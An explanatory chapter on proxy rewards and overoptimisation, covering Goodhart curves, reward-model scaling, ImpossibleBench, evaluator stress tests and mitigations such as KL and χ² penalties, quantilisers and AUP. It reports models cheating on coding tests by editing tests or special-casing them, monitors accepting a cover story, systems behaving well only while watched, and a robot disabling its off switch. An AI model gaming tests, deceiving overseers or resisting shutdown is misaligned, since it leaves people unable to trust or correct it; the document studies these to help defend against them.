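With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this curve peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

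Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL for the same improvement, so a tester shouldn't assume that a KL distance that is safe for one method is safe for the other. A system can move far from its starting point without becoming better or worse. For example, a chatbot that switched from British to American spelling would have a higher KL but might have the same scores. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

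### Why the curve turns down

If noise in the proxy follows a normal distribution, as luck did in the exam example, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. Such noise therefore cannot explain the fall, though Gao and colleagues interpret part of the gap between the lines as its effect.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data. The reward model may then learn to give higher scores for length itself, and a system that optimises those scores will write longer and longer answers until the extra length makes them worse.

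Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the harm built up more slowly. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

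A tester can reuse Gao and colleagues' method more safely than their numerical results. The gold model produced their training data, so the labels contained none of the mistakes people make about their own preferences. If evaluators reward a robot hand for seeming to grasp a ball, and the same evaluators provide the held-out measure, the score will keep rising even if the hand never grasps the ball. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out this kind of error, and they warn that the trends may break down for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

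### How much data the proxy has seen

The 2022 experiments did not settle how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

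They also proved a ceiling for a simplified model in which the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution. However cleverly someone uses M comparisons, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL that the system may use, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Suppose p is 0.01 and M is 100,000. The logarithm is then about 7.6, so allowing more KL than that doesn't raise the ceiling, which stays at about 3.9σ. With a hundred times as much data, the ceiling is about 4.9σ, only 27% higher.

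A designer with little data should therefore optimise less. Because the ceiling is only the most that anyone could gain from the data, the designer still needs a trial to find where a particular reward model starts to fail.

The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted dependence on data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But log M alone explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than its square root when the researchers added noise to the labels. The larger proxies gave clearer support for the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on systems modified by reinforcement learning.

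Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the held-out measure and found that the law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Discouraging long answers didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

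### Sudden failures

A smooth curve gives a tester some warning, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with very little. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations and trained increasingly capable systems on each proxy. They mostly varied the size of the neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better sensors. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as capability grew, and with four of those five it fell suddenly.

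| Simulation | True objective | Proxy | What more capable systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Average speed replaces commute time | Stopped on the ramp so that cars on the highway need not slow down |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Political cost left out | Imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection |
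| Diabetes | Low total cost of treatment | Low health risk | Gave more insulin |
| Video game | High score | Staying alive with little shooting | Flew better and scored more |

Small networks in the traffic simulation let the cars merge, which slowed the highway a little. Above a certain size, the networks learned to keep them from merging. Laidlaw and colleagues later studied the same kind of failure on a highway with blocked ramps. A tester who had tried only the small networks would have seen the proxy work and, by extending the trend, would have predicted that it would keep working.

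Watching the proxy would not always have revealed the hacking either. In one traffic experiment, giving the system finer control left the proxy score about the same while the true reward fell. In most of the cases, proxy and true reward correlated positively across 30 sample trajectories, even when hacking had occurred.

The diabetes example depends on whose preferences count. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cannot easily afford treatment. At their prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The extra insulin given by the larger networks cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might still prefer the larger networks' treatment, in which case the proxy has not failed.

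These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger language model did not overoptimise more. But they compared only two sizes, and both models could already write fluently before the optimisation. The networks in the simulations learned from scratch, and the small ones may have been unable to carry out the harmful strategy. Until someone resolves this, a tester should repeat the trial whenever the system becomes more capable, even if the proxy is unchanged.

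A tester who cannot measure the true reward during use might look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues compared each system's choices with those of a smaller system that people had checked, and treated large differences as a sign of hacking. One detector rated a bad system as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a highway bottleneck but 45% of the time in the epidemic simulation, where guessing would score 50%. Another scored 88% on the epidemic and 57% on one version of the merging traffic. Every detector they reported scored below 60% in at least one test, so a tester would have to know which kind of failure to expect before relying on one.

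### Tasks with no honest solution

Held-out measures are hard to find for some work. When a program passes its tests, for example, an expert may need hours to check whether it does what the client asked. A tester can avoid this problem by setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so that a passing score is enough to show that a loophole was used.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems. Each problem comes with a written description and unit tests, which run the code and check its output. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description. For a function meant to recognise prime numbers, an altered test might pass only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they kept the original test and added a contradictory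 one, so that no ordinary function could pass both.

ImpossibleBench checked its altered tests from SWE-bench, the larger of its two collections, by running the known correct solution and an empty one. It removed any task that either solution passed, since that task was not impossible. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed expected answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. The same check wasn't possible for LiveCodeBench, the other collection, because it has no standard solutions.

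The models were instructed to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with a changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models passed by editing the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted their own runs so they could give different answers to the same question. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, which let it pass two tests that required different words.

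Small changes in the set-up had very large effects:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace the loosest ones | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| Model can stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating on SWE-bench close to zero, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Allowing several attempts raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

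These rates depend heavily on a few sentences of instruction, so they are not a fixed trait of a model. They also count only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails looks as honest as one that stops. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

A programmer might also object that tests sometimes reflect what a client wants better than an out-of-date description does. This objection is somewhat convincing for the looser instructions, but much less so for the strict ones, which told the model what to do when the tests and the description disagreed.

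Zhong and colleagues used the known cheats from the impossible tasks to test language models as monitors. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one transcript, the task was to stop using some outdated settings, but the altered test required one. The model followed the test and wrote that it was preserving backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation. A held-out measure of this kind would have missed about half of the cheating on SWE-bench, the sort of work where people most need help with checking.

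Researchers can also plant loopholes during training to see whether a model learns to exploit them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a conference paper from 2026, describes four games with different loopholes, including one in which a model can tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluates itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Stress tests for the evaluator

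When a score has gone up and no loophole is obvious, a tester can vary the system's output in controlled ways and see how the score changes. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025, revised January 2026) propose a test of this kind in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. It separates the part of an improvement due to content from the part due to things such as formatting or, in simulations, errors in the physics.

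Suppose training raises a chatbot's average score from 5 to 9. The tester rewrites the new answers as plain paragraphs, keeping every fact and argument, and the average drops to 6. Three of the four points therefore came from headings, bullet points and bold type. If the tester then inserts a factual error into each answer and the score stays at 6, the evaluator is not checking facts.

The score should stay the same when a rewrite preserves quality and fall when a rewrite damages it. *MAWILE* (2026), a set of tools for inspecting language models that act as judges, builds on earlier tests of both kinds. One inserted known defects into answers to see whether judges detected them. Another reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning to see whether its decisions stayed the same.

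Stress tests take little effort because nobody has to judge how good an answer is, only whether a change to it should matter. People can still disagree about that. Bullet points make a list of ingredients easier to use but can make an argument harder to follow, so a score that rises when they are added is not always wrong. A stress test also covers only the features someone thought to change, a weakness it shares with comparing a list of trajectories on paper.

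### When the grader is wrong

A grader can also reject good work, and the plot of the proxy against the held-out measure then misleads in the other direction. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set.

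Because of these flaws, a system that scores well over 84% may have guessed or remembered details that the problem never mentioned. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which suggests remembering. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It also audited SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, in 2026. Together, the two audits found graders that rejected correct work and tasks that were broken.

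The flaws matter less for the impossible versions of the same problems. No honest solution should pass those, so an overly strict grader does no harm.

Even with a sound grader, the tester still has to decide how to count cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that agents that can run code have many new ways to find unintended solutions. It cites the AI evaluation organisation METR, which saw models modify tests or scoring code to get higher scores.

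METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can depend heavily on how it scores cheating. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on the scoring.

Such a range can arise from how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. It succeeds on 70% of the tasks if cheating counts as success and 30% if it counts as failure. If the tester excludes the four tasks it cheated on, the model succeeds on three out of six, or 50%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so these tasks are below the horizon under the first rule, above it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

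None of the rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for estimating how much useful work the model will do. But a model that cheated on a task might have completed it honestly without the loophole, so the low score may understate its ability. A tester can remove some of this uncertainty by closing the loophole and rerunning the task.

### Using up a held-out measure

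A designer who finds that the held-out measure falls may want to add it to the training objective. Sometimes this is right, because it adds something people want that the proxy had left out. But training then favours any way of raising the measure, so the measure becomes another proxy and can no longer serve as independent evidence.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a good system. The held-out test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones, so a system that passes has a 90% chance of being good. The designer then trains on the test until every good system and 95% of bad ones pass. If this training taught bad systems to pass without making any of them good, half of all systems are still bad, and a system that passes now has a 51% chance of being good.

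Training on the test could also have improved the systems. If it raised the share of good ones from 50% to 95%, a system that passes would have about a 95% chance of being good, which is better than before. The test can't distinguish these two outcomes, because nearly everything passes in both, so the designer needs a third measure to find out which one occurred.

Choosing between finished systems also makes a measure less reliable, though more slowly than optimising it directly. If 20 saved copies are all equally good and a held-out score has a random error of about 1 point, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 1.9 points too high on average. A designer who publishes that score therefore overstates the system's quality. The designer can avoid this by choosing the copy with one set of judgements and measuring its quality with another.

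Language models can also be trained on a benchmark by accident. Once a benchmark is public, its problems and solutions circulate on the internet, and the next model may learn from them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping some problems private delays this, but it also makes the grader harder for outsiders to audit, and an audit uncovered the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### Good behaviour that ends with the test

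A trial may not show how a capable AI system behaves outside the trial, because the system might behave differently when engineers are watching. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts this with car safety, where a laboratory crash is a fairly good guide to a crash on the road because being watched doesn't change how a car behaves.

The essay calls one version of this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while concealing his use of performance-enhancing drugs. Suppose engineers find that an AI system sometimes falsifies a website's loading time instead of speeding the site up. They change its training, and the falsified figures disappear from their tests. The system may have become more honest, become better at falsifying figures, or learned to tell when someone would catch it. All three would produce the same improvement on the held-out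 measure.

If the system has learned only to avoid getting caught, frequent and unpredictable checks during ordinary use could still keep its work honest. These checks would fail in the situation the essay names after King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how his daughters treated him while he still had power over them. Two of them were loving until he gave it up. Similarly, a system might behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down, and no test can show what it would do once they can't, because people are still in control during a test.

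A proxy can also fail after a successful trial even when nothing was concealed. Suppose a trial of the cars uses commute time as its held-out measure and finds no problem. Once thousands of the cars are on real roads, other drivers learn that the cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. The simulated drivers never adapted like this, so the cars meet situations that were not in the trial. The designers can keep measuring commute times after the launch, but any delays they find will already be affecting real people.

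## Turning a test into a design rule

No test covers every situation a system will meet, so designers also need systems that behave tolerably when the proxy has an undetected fault. One way to get them is to turn the reasoning behind a test into a design rule. A design rule is an instruction for building or training a system, based on what a test showed. Every such rule relies on information that designers must supply, and it can fail when that information is wrong.

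### Reading the reward as evidence

A tester can list the reward functions that a set of training runs would not rule out, as Armstrong did for the maze. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the robot do this itself. It treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets that function in light of the situations she designed it for.

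In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward function does not include lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way to the target.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the places they have in mind. The robot can then work backwards from Alice's choice:

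P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

w is a candidate for the true reward, a list of weights on features such as dirt and grass. P(w) is the prior, or how plausible that candidate was before the robot received the proxy. φ lists the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the proxy in training, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing proxies. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, which prevents a candidate from being favoured just because it gives every behaviour a high value.

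Suppose Alice had only two proxies to choose from. One sends the robot along a dirt path, and the other sends it on a shorter route over the grass. She chooses the first.

| Candidate for what Alice wants | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she writes the dirt proxy, if β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds grass | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| She doesn't mind grass | 1 | 2 | 27% |

If both candidates started out equally plausible, the robot now gives "she minds grass" a 77% chance. With β at 5, the chance rises to more than 99%.

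We can split each candidate into two versions, one in which lava is terrible and one in which it is wonderful. No training route crosses lava, so both versions assign the same value to any given training route. Alice's proxy is therefore equally likely under either version, and it leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

A robot that is unsure about lava may still drive into it. Suppose it draws three plausible weights for lava, −10, 0 and 12. Their average is about 0.7, so a robot that maximised the average would drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead judges a route by the worst of the sampled weights. The worst case depends on where the designer sets zero, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when the researchers set zero at the average of what it would have met in training.

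They tested the method on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, it avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the proxy literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other as a target. The robot went to a real target, on which both sensors agreed.

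In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no terrain label. The method still helped when Alice's proxy was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot scored it.

The main complaint about this rule is that it makes the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid good things it had never met, such as "a giant pot of gold". If a new map had a paved road that Alice would love, some of the robot's samples would give paving a very low value, so it would stay on the dirt. Such a robot can do less when more of the world is new. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and here one question about paving would be enough.

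The rule can also fail because of the prior. If Alice recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what she wants, so inference could not find one.

### Keeping several readings of the data

Many images in one collection of chest X-rays show patients whose collapsed lung is already being treated with a thin drain. A classifier trained on these images may learn to look for the drain and so miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Armstrong's solution to the same problem in his dumbbell example was to separate the two features and ask people which one they meant.

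Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed an algorithm that does this, called DivDis:

1. Train a neural network with two or more outputs, called heads, and teach each head to label the training examples correctly.
2. At the same time, feed the network unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use it, and train the heads to give statistically independent answers on them.
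3. Find the examples on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Suppose the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A head can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. The table shows how three possible heads would label four new photographs.

| Photograph | Looks at the animal | Looks at the background | Reverses the animal head |
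|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |

The reversed head always disagrees with the animal head but relies on the same feature. Training for disagreement alone could therefore produce two heads that use the same feature. DivDis instead minimises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If the four photographs are equally common, the animal head shares one bit of information with its reverse and none with the background head. Labelling one photograph of a cow on sand then shows which head to keep.

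Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every training image showed a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds photographed on land. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two networks trained separately and combined reached 34.8%. Choosing the better of two separately trained networks reached only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new setting than two competing methods did with 128.

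Results on photographs of celebrities were much weaker. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was 55.0%, barely better than guessing between two labels. A competing method reached 81.1%, but only when the researchers used group labels to choose its settings. Without group labels, its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

DivDis needs unlabelled examples in which the features don't always appear together. If every new photograph of a cow also has grass in it, training won't lead one head to rely on the animal and the other on the background. DivDis also needs enough heads. Armstrong's maze left at least six reward functions possible, so a system with two heads might not learn the intended one, and the person answering the questions would then have to choose between two wrong ones.

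### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Testing a proxy on data usually shows how well it works on ordinary behaviour. A cautious designer can therefore let the system optimise the proxy but keep the system close to that behaviour.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, chooses at random from the best-scoring part of ordinary behaviour. For example, a designer might rank everything human drivers do by the proxy and have the car pick at random from the top tenth. If q is the share it picks from, no behaviour can become more than 1/q times as common as it is in ordinary behaviour. So if ordinary behaviour causes an average harm of C, the quantiliser causes an average harm of at most C/q, even if all the harm lies among the top scorers. With C = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.01.

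The five behaviours A to E show how useful this limit is. Suppose E makes up one case in a thousand and the other four are equally common.

| Share the system picks from | Chance of E | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 2.49 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 3.91 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 3.10 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −5 |

Picking from the top 10% is much better than ordinary behaviour, even though the system chooses E ten times as often. At the top 0.1%, the quantiliser is a maximiser. A designer who didn't know how common E was could not tell from the proxy which row was best.

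The limit also weakens when the system makes many decisions. If it picks from the top tenth at each of three steps, a whole trajectory can become 1,000 times as common, and a harm of 0.001 can grow to 1. To avoid this, the designer would have to rank whole trajectories rather than individual steps. A quantiliser is also little use when people want something that hardly ever occurs in ordinary behaviour, such as a better operation than any surgeon has performed.

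### Penalties on KL

Designers of language models more often let the system choose freely but charge it for moving away from its starting point. They usually measure the movement by KL, which Gao and colleagues used to track optimisation. Training then maximises

average proxy score − β × KL,

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the system will stay where the reward model is accurate.

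In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this hope can fail completely. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. For light-tailed errors, the probability falls at least about as fast as an exponential. For heavy-tailed errors, it falls more slowly, so enormous errors remain comparatively likely.

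Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of an error of at least t. A language model can then raise its average score by 10 or more if it very occasionally gives an answer with a huge error.

| Size of error | How often the starting model makes it | How often the new model makes it | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
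| At least 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

As the error gets bigger, the model has to make it less often to get the same gain, and the KL shrinks towards zero. In the bottom row, the model gives its usual answers 99,999 times out of 100,000. Its score rises by at least 10, the penalty is almost zero, and users get practically the same value as before. If the errors were light-tailed, with a chance of e^−t of an error of at least t, the same gain would require a KL of about 10 in every row.

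Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed with no upper limit. The proof of failure shows only that bad policies with high scores and low KL exist, and training may not find them.

They therefore looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model followed roughly a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the reward models scored unusually highly. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL of 13.35. These results suggest that such models don't have the problem, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

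Light tails do not explain why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the quality of the answer. For example, a grader might mark excellent and terrible essays exactly but mediocre ones very erratically, while still being right on average at every level of quality. If the errors on mediocre essays are large enough, the highest marks will all go to lucky mediocre essays, and picking by mark will stop finding excellent ones.

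Quantilisers have the same weakness. When errors are independent of true value and their tails are heavy enough, raising the minimum score for the behaviours a quantiliser picks from eventually gives people no more value than ordinary behaviour does. The limit C/q still caps the harm.

Clipping the scores would remove the heavy tail, but it can also create a bad proxy, as with Knox's collision penalty. For example, a program that trades shares would no longer treat a huge loss as worse than a large one.

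### A penalty based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a different penalty from their definition of a proxy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on ordinary behaviour. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where each gain is the improvement over ordinary behaviour, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the system has moved. For everything the system does, it takes the number of times more common that behaviour has become, averages these numbers over the system's own behaviour and subtracts 1.

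Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, and the true reward has improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2, so the lower bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen. A designer who knows r can calculate this bound without measuring the true reward of the new system.

A designer could apply the formula by training the system to maximise its proxy score minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty weakens as the correlation r rises. In the example with E at one case in a thousand, r is about 0.91 and λ is about 0.46. Always choosing E has a χ² of 999, so the penalty lowers its score from 10 to about −4.7. Always choosing D has a χ² of about 3, so its score falls only from 4 to 3.2.

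A system that can mix behaviours would do best under this penalty by choosing D about 97% of the time and still choosing E about 3% of the time. The average value to people would be 3.7, well above the 2.49 they started with. Under a KL penalty with the same multiplier, the system would choose E more than 99.9% of the time. Raising the KL multiplier to 2 would cut E to about 4%, but the system would choose A, B and C so often that the average value would be only 2.8.

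Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change that matters more for systems that act over many steps. Language model training normally penalises unusual actions, while their method penalises unusual combinations of situation and action. In their simulation of diabetes, the true objective is the patient's health, and the proxy also rewards spending less on insulin. A dose slightly below normal is not an unusual action, but a patient who gets slightly too little every time ends up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations therefore discourages this underdosing far more than penalising unusual actions does.

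The table gives the true reward after training, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

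Penalising situations worked very well for diabetes, where penalising actions left patients no better off than before. In the epidemic, every kind of penalty prevented a disaster but missed most of the possible improvement, probably because the best policies were far from ordinary behaviour. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions, and χ² did slightly better than KL.

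These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer could not choose the strength that way outside a simulation. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty. Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate it.

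### Stopping early

A designer with a held-out measure can stop training when that measure peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to stop in time using only the proxy and an estimate of how wrong it could be.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in which policies get better. The proxy and the true reward point in slightly different directions.

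For example, a cleaner has ten hours to divide between floors and windows. The proxy gives 2 points for an hour on floors and 1 for an hour on windows, while the owner values an hour on floors at 1 and an hour on windows at 2. The angle between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) is about 37 degrees. Starting from no work, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of floors for every hour of windows, which also pleases the owner. At that ratio, the ten hours run out after 6 hours 40 minutes on floors and 3 hours 20 minutes on windows.

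| Stage | Hours on floors | Hours on windows | Proxy score | Value to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No time left | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Proxy maximised | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

From then on, the cleaner can raise the proxy only by taking time away from windows, and each such trade leaves the owner worse off. Geometrically, the path has reached the edge of the shape and must follow it. Following the edge does not always hurt, but it becomes riskier as the path turns further from the proxy's direction.

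The path also becomes less productive as it turns. Karwowski and colleagues use this as a warning signal. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the designer should stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × (length of the proxy).

The cleaner's proxy has length √5, or about 2.24, and rises by that much per unit of movement until the time runs out. Along the edge it rises by only 0.71. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so the cleaner stops when it reaches the edge, at the best point for the owner. With θ wrongly set at 10 degrees, the threshold is only 0.39, so the cleaner continues along the edge until no windows get cleaned.

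Setting the threshold too high also loses value because the cleaner stops too early. Suppose the owner values floors at 2 and windows at 1.5. Continuing to the end would then be worth 20, but with θ at 37 degrees the cleaner would stop at a value of 18.3. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as continuing would reduce the value under at least one possible true reward within the allowed angle.

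In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Since about four fifths of the cases had no fall to prevent, designers should weigh this loss against the harm a fall would do. The rule could be worth using in a system that gives insulin, but probably not in one that recommends films.

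### Preserving other options

Some of the worst mistakes are hard to undo. Designers can correct a factory robot's bad reward function after it drives to the wrong place, but correcting the function won't repair an expensive machine that the robot has broken. One response is to penalise actions with a large impact, which requires a way to tell large impacts from small ones.

Turner asked readers to imagine events and notice which feel like a big deal. Losing your passport the night before a flight probably does, while a pebble rolling over on a distant planet does not. An event plausibly feels like a big deal because it changes how well you can get what you want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add in *Conservative Agency* that very different goals often depend on the same events. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. A robot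 that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably remain able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is.

Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the system a main reward R and several auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, the system learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could collect of that reward after taking action a in situation s. The rest of the method is

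penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where λ now sets how cautious the system is, and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, do nothing).

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary rewards and a crate is in its way. It can push the crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, or step around it.

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Push the crate | Step around it |
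|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6.1 |

Pushing the crate changes the values by 10 in total, and stepping around it changes them by 0.3. With a scale of 24 and λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.28 points for pushing and less than 0.01 for stepping around. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, the robot will take quite a long detour to avoid pushing the crate.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that hides from its designers to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

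Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five small gridworlds, including one with a crate like this. They gave each system 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 points for a side effect, but hid the deduction from the system. AUP could finish the crate task without the side effect using as few as five random auxiliary rewards. Side effects returned when λ was too low, and when it was above 1 the robot never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful.

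The simplest version failed in a gridworld where people would switch the robot off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. The formula compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. After that step the robot could still disable the switch, so doing nothing seems to sacrifice very little reward. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the robot remains on, and each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the last. Remaining on forever is worth 250 points, but the penalty for disabling the switch is just 1. The researchers' solution is to have the robot predict what would happen if it kept doing nothing for several more steps. They used nine, so a harm that began on the twentieth step could still go undetected.

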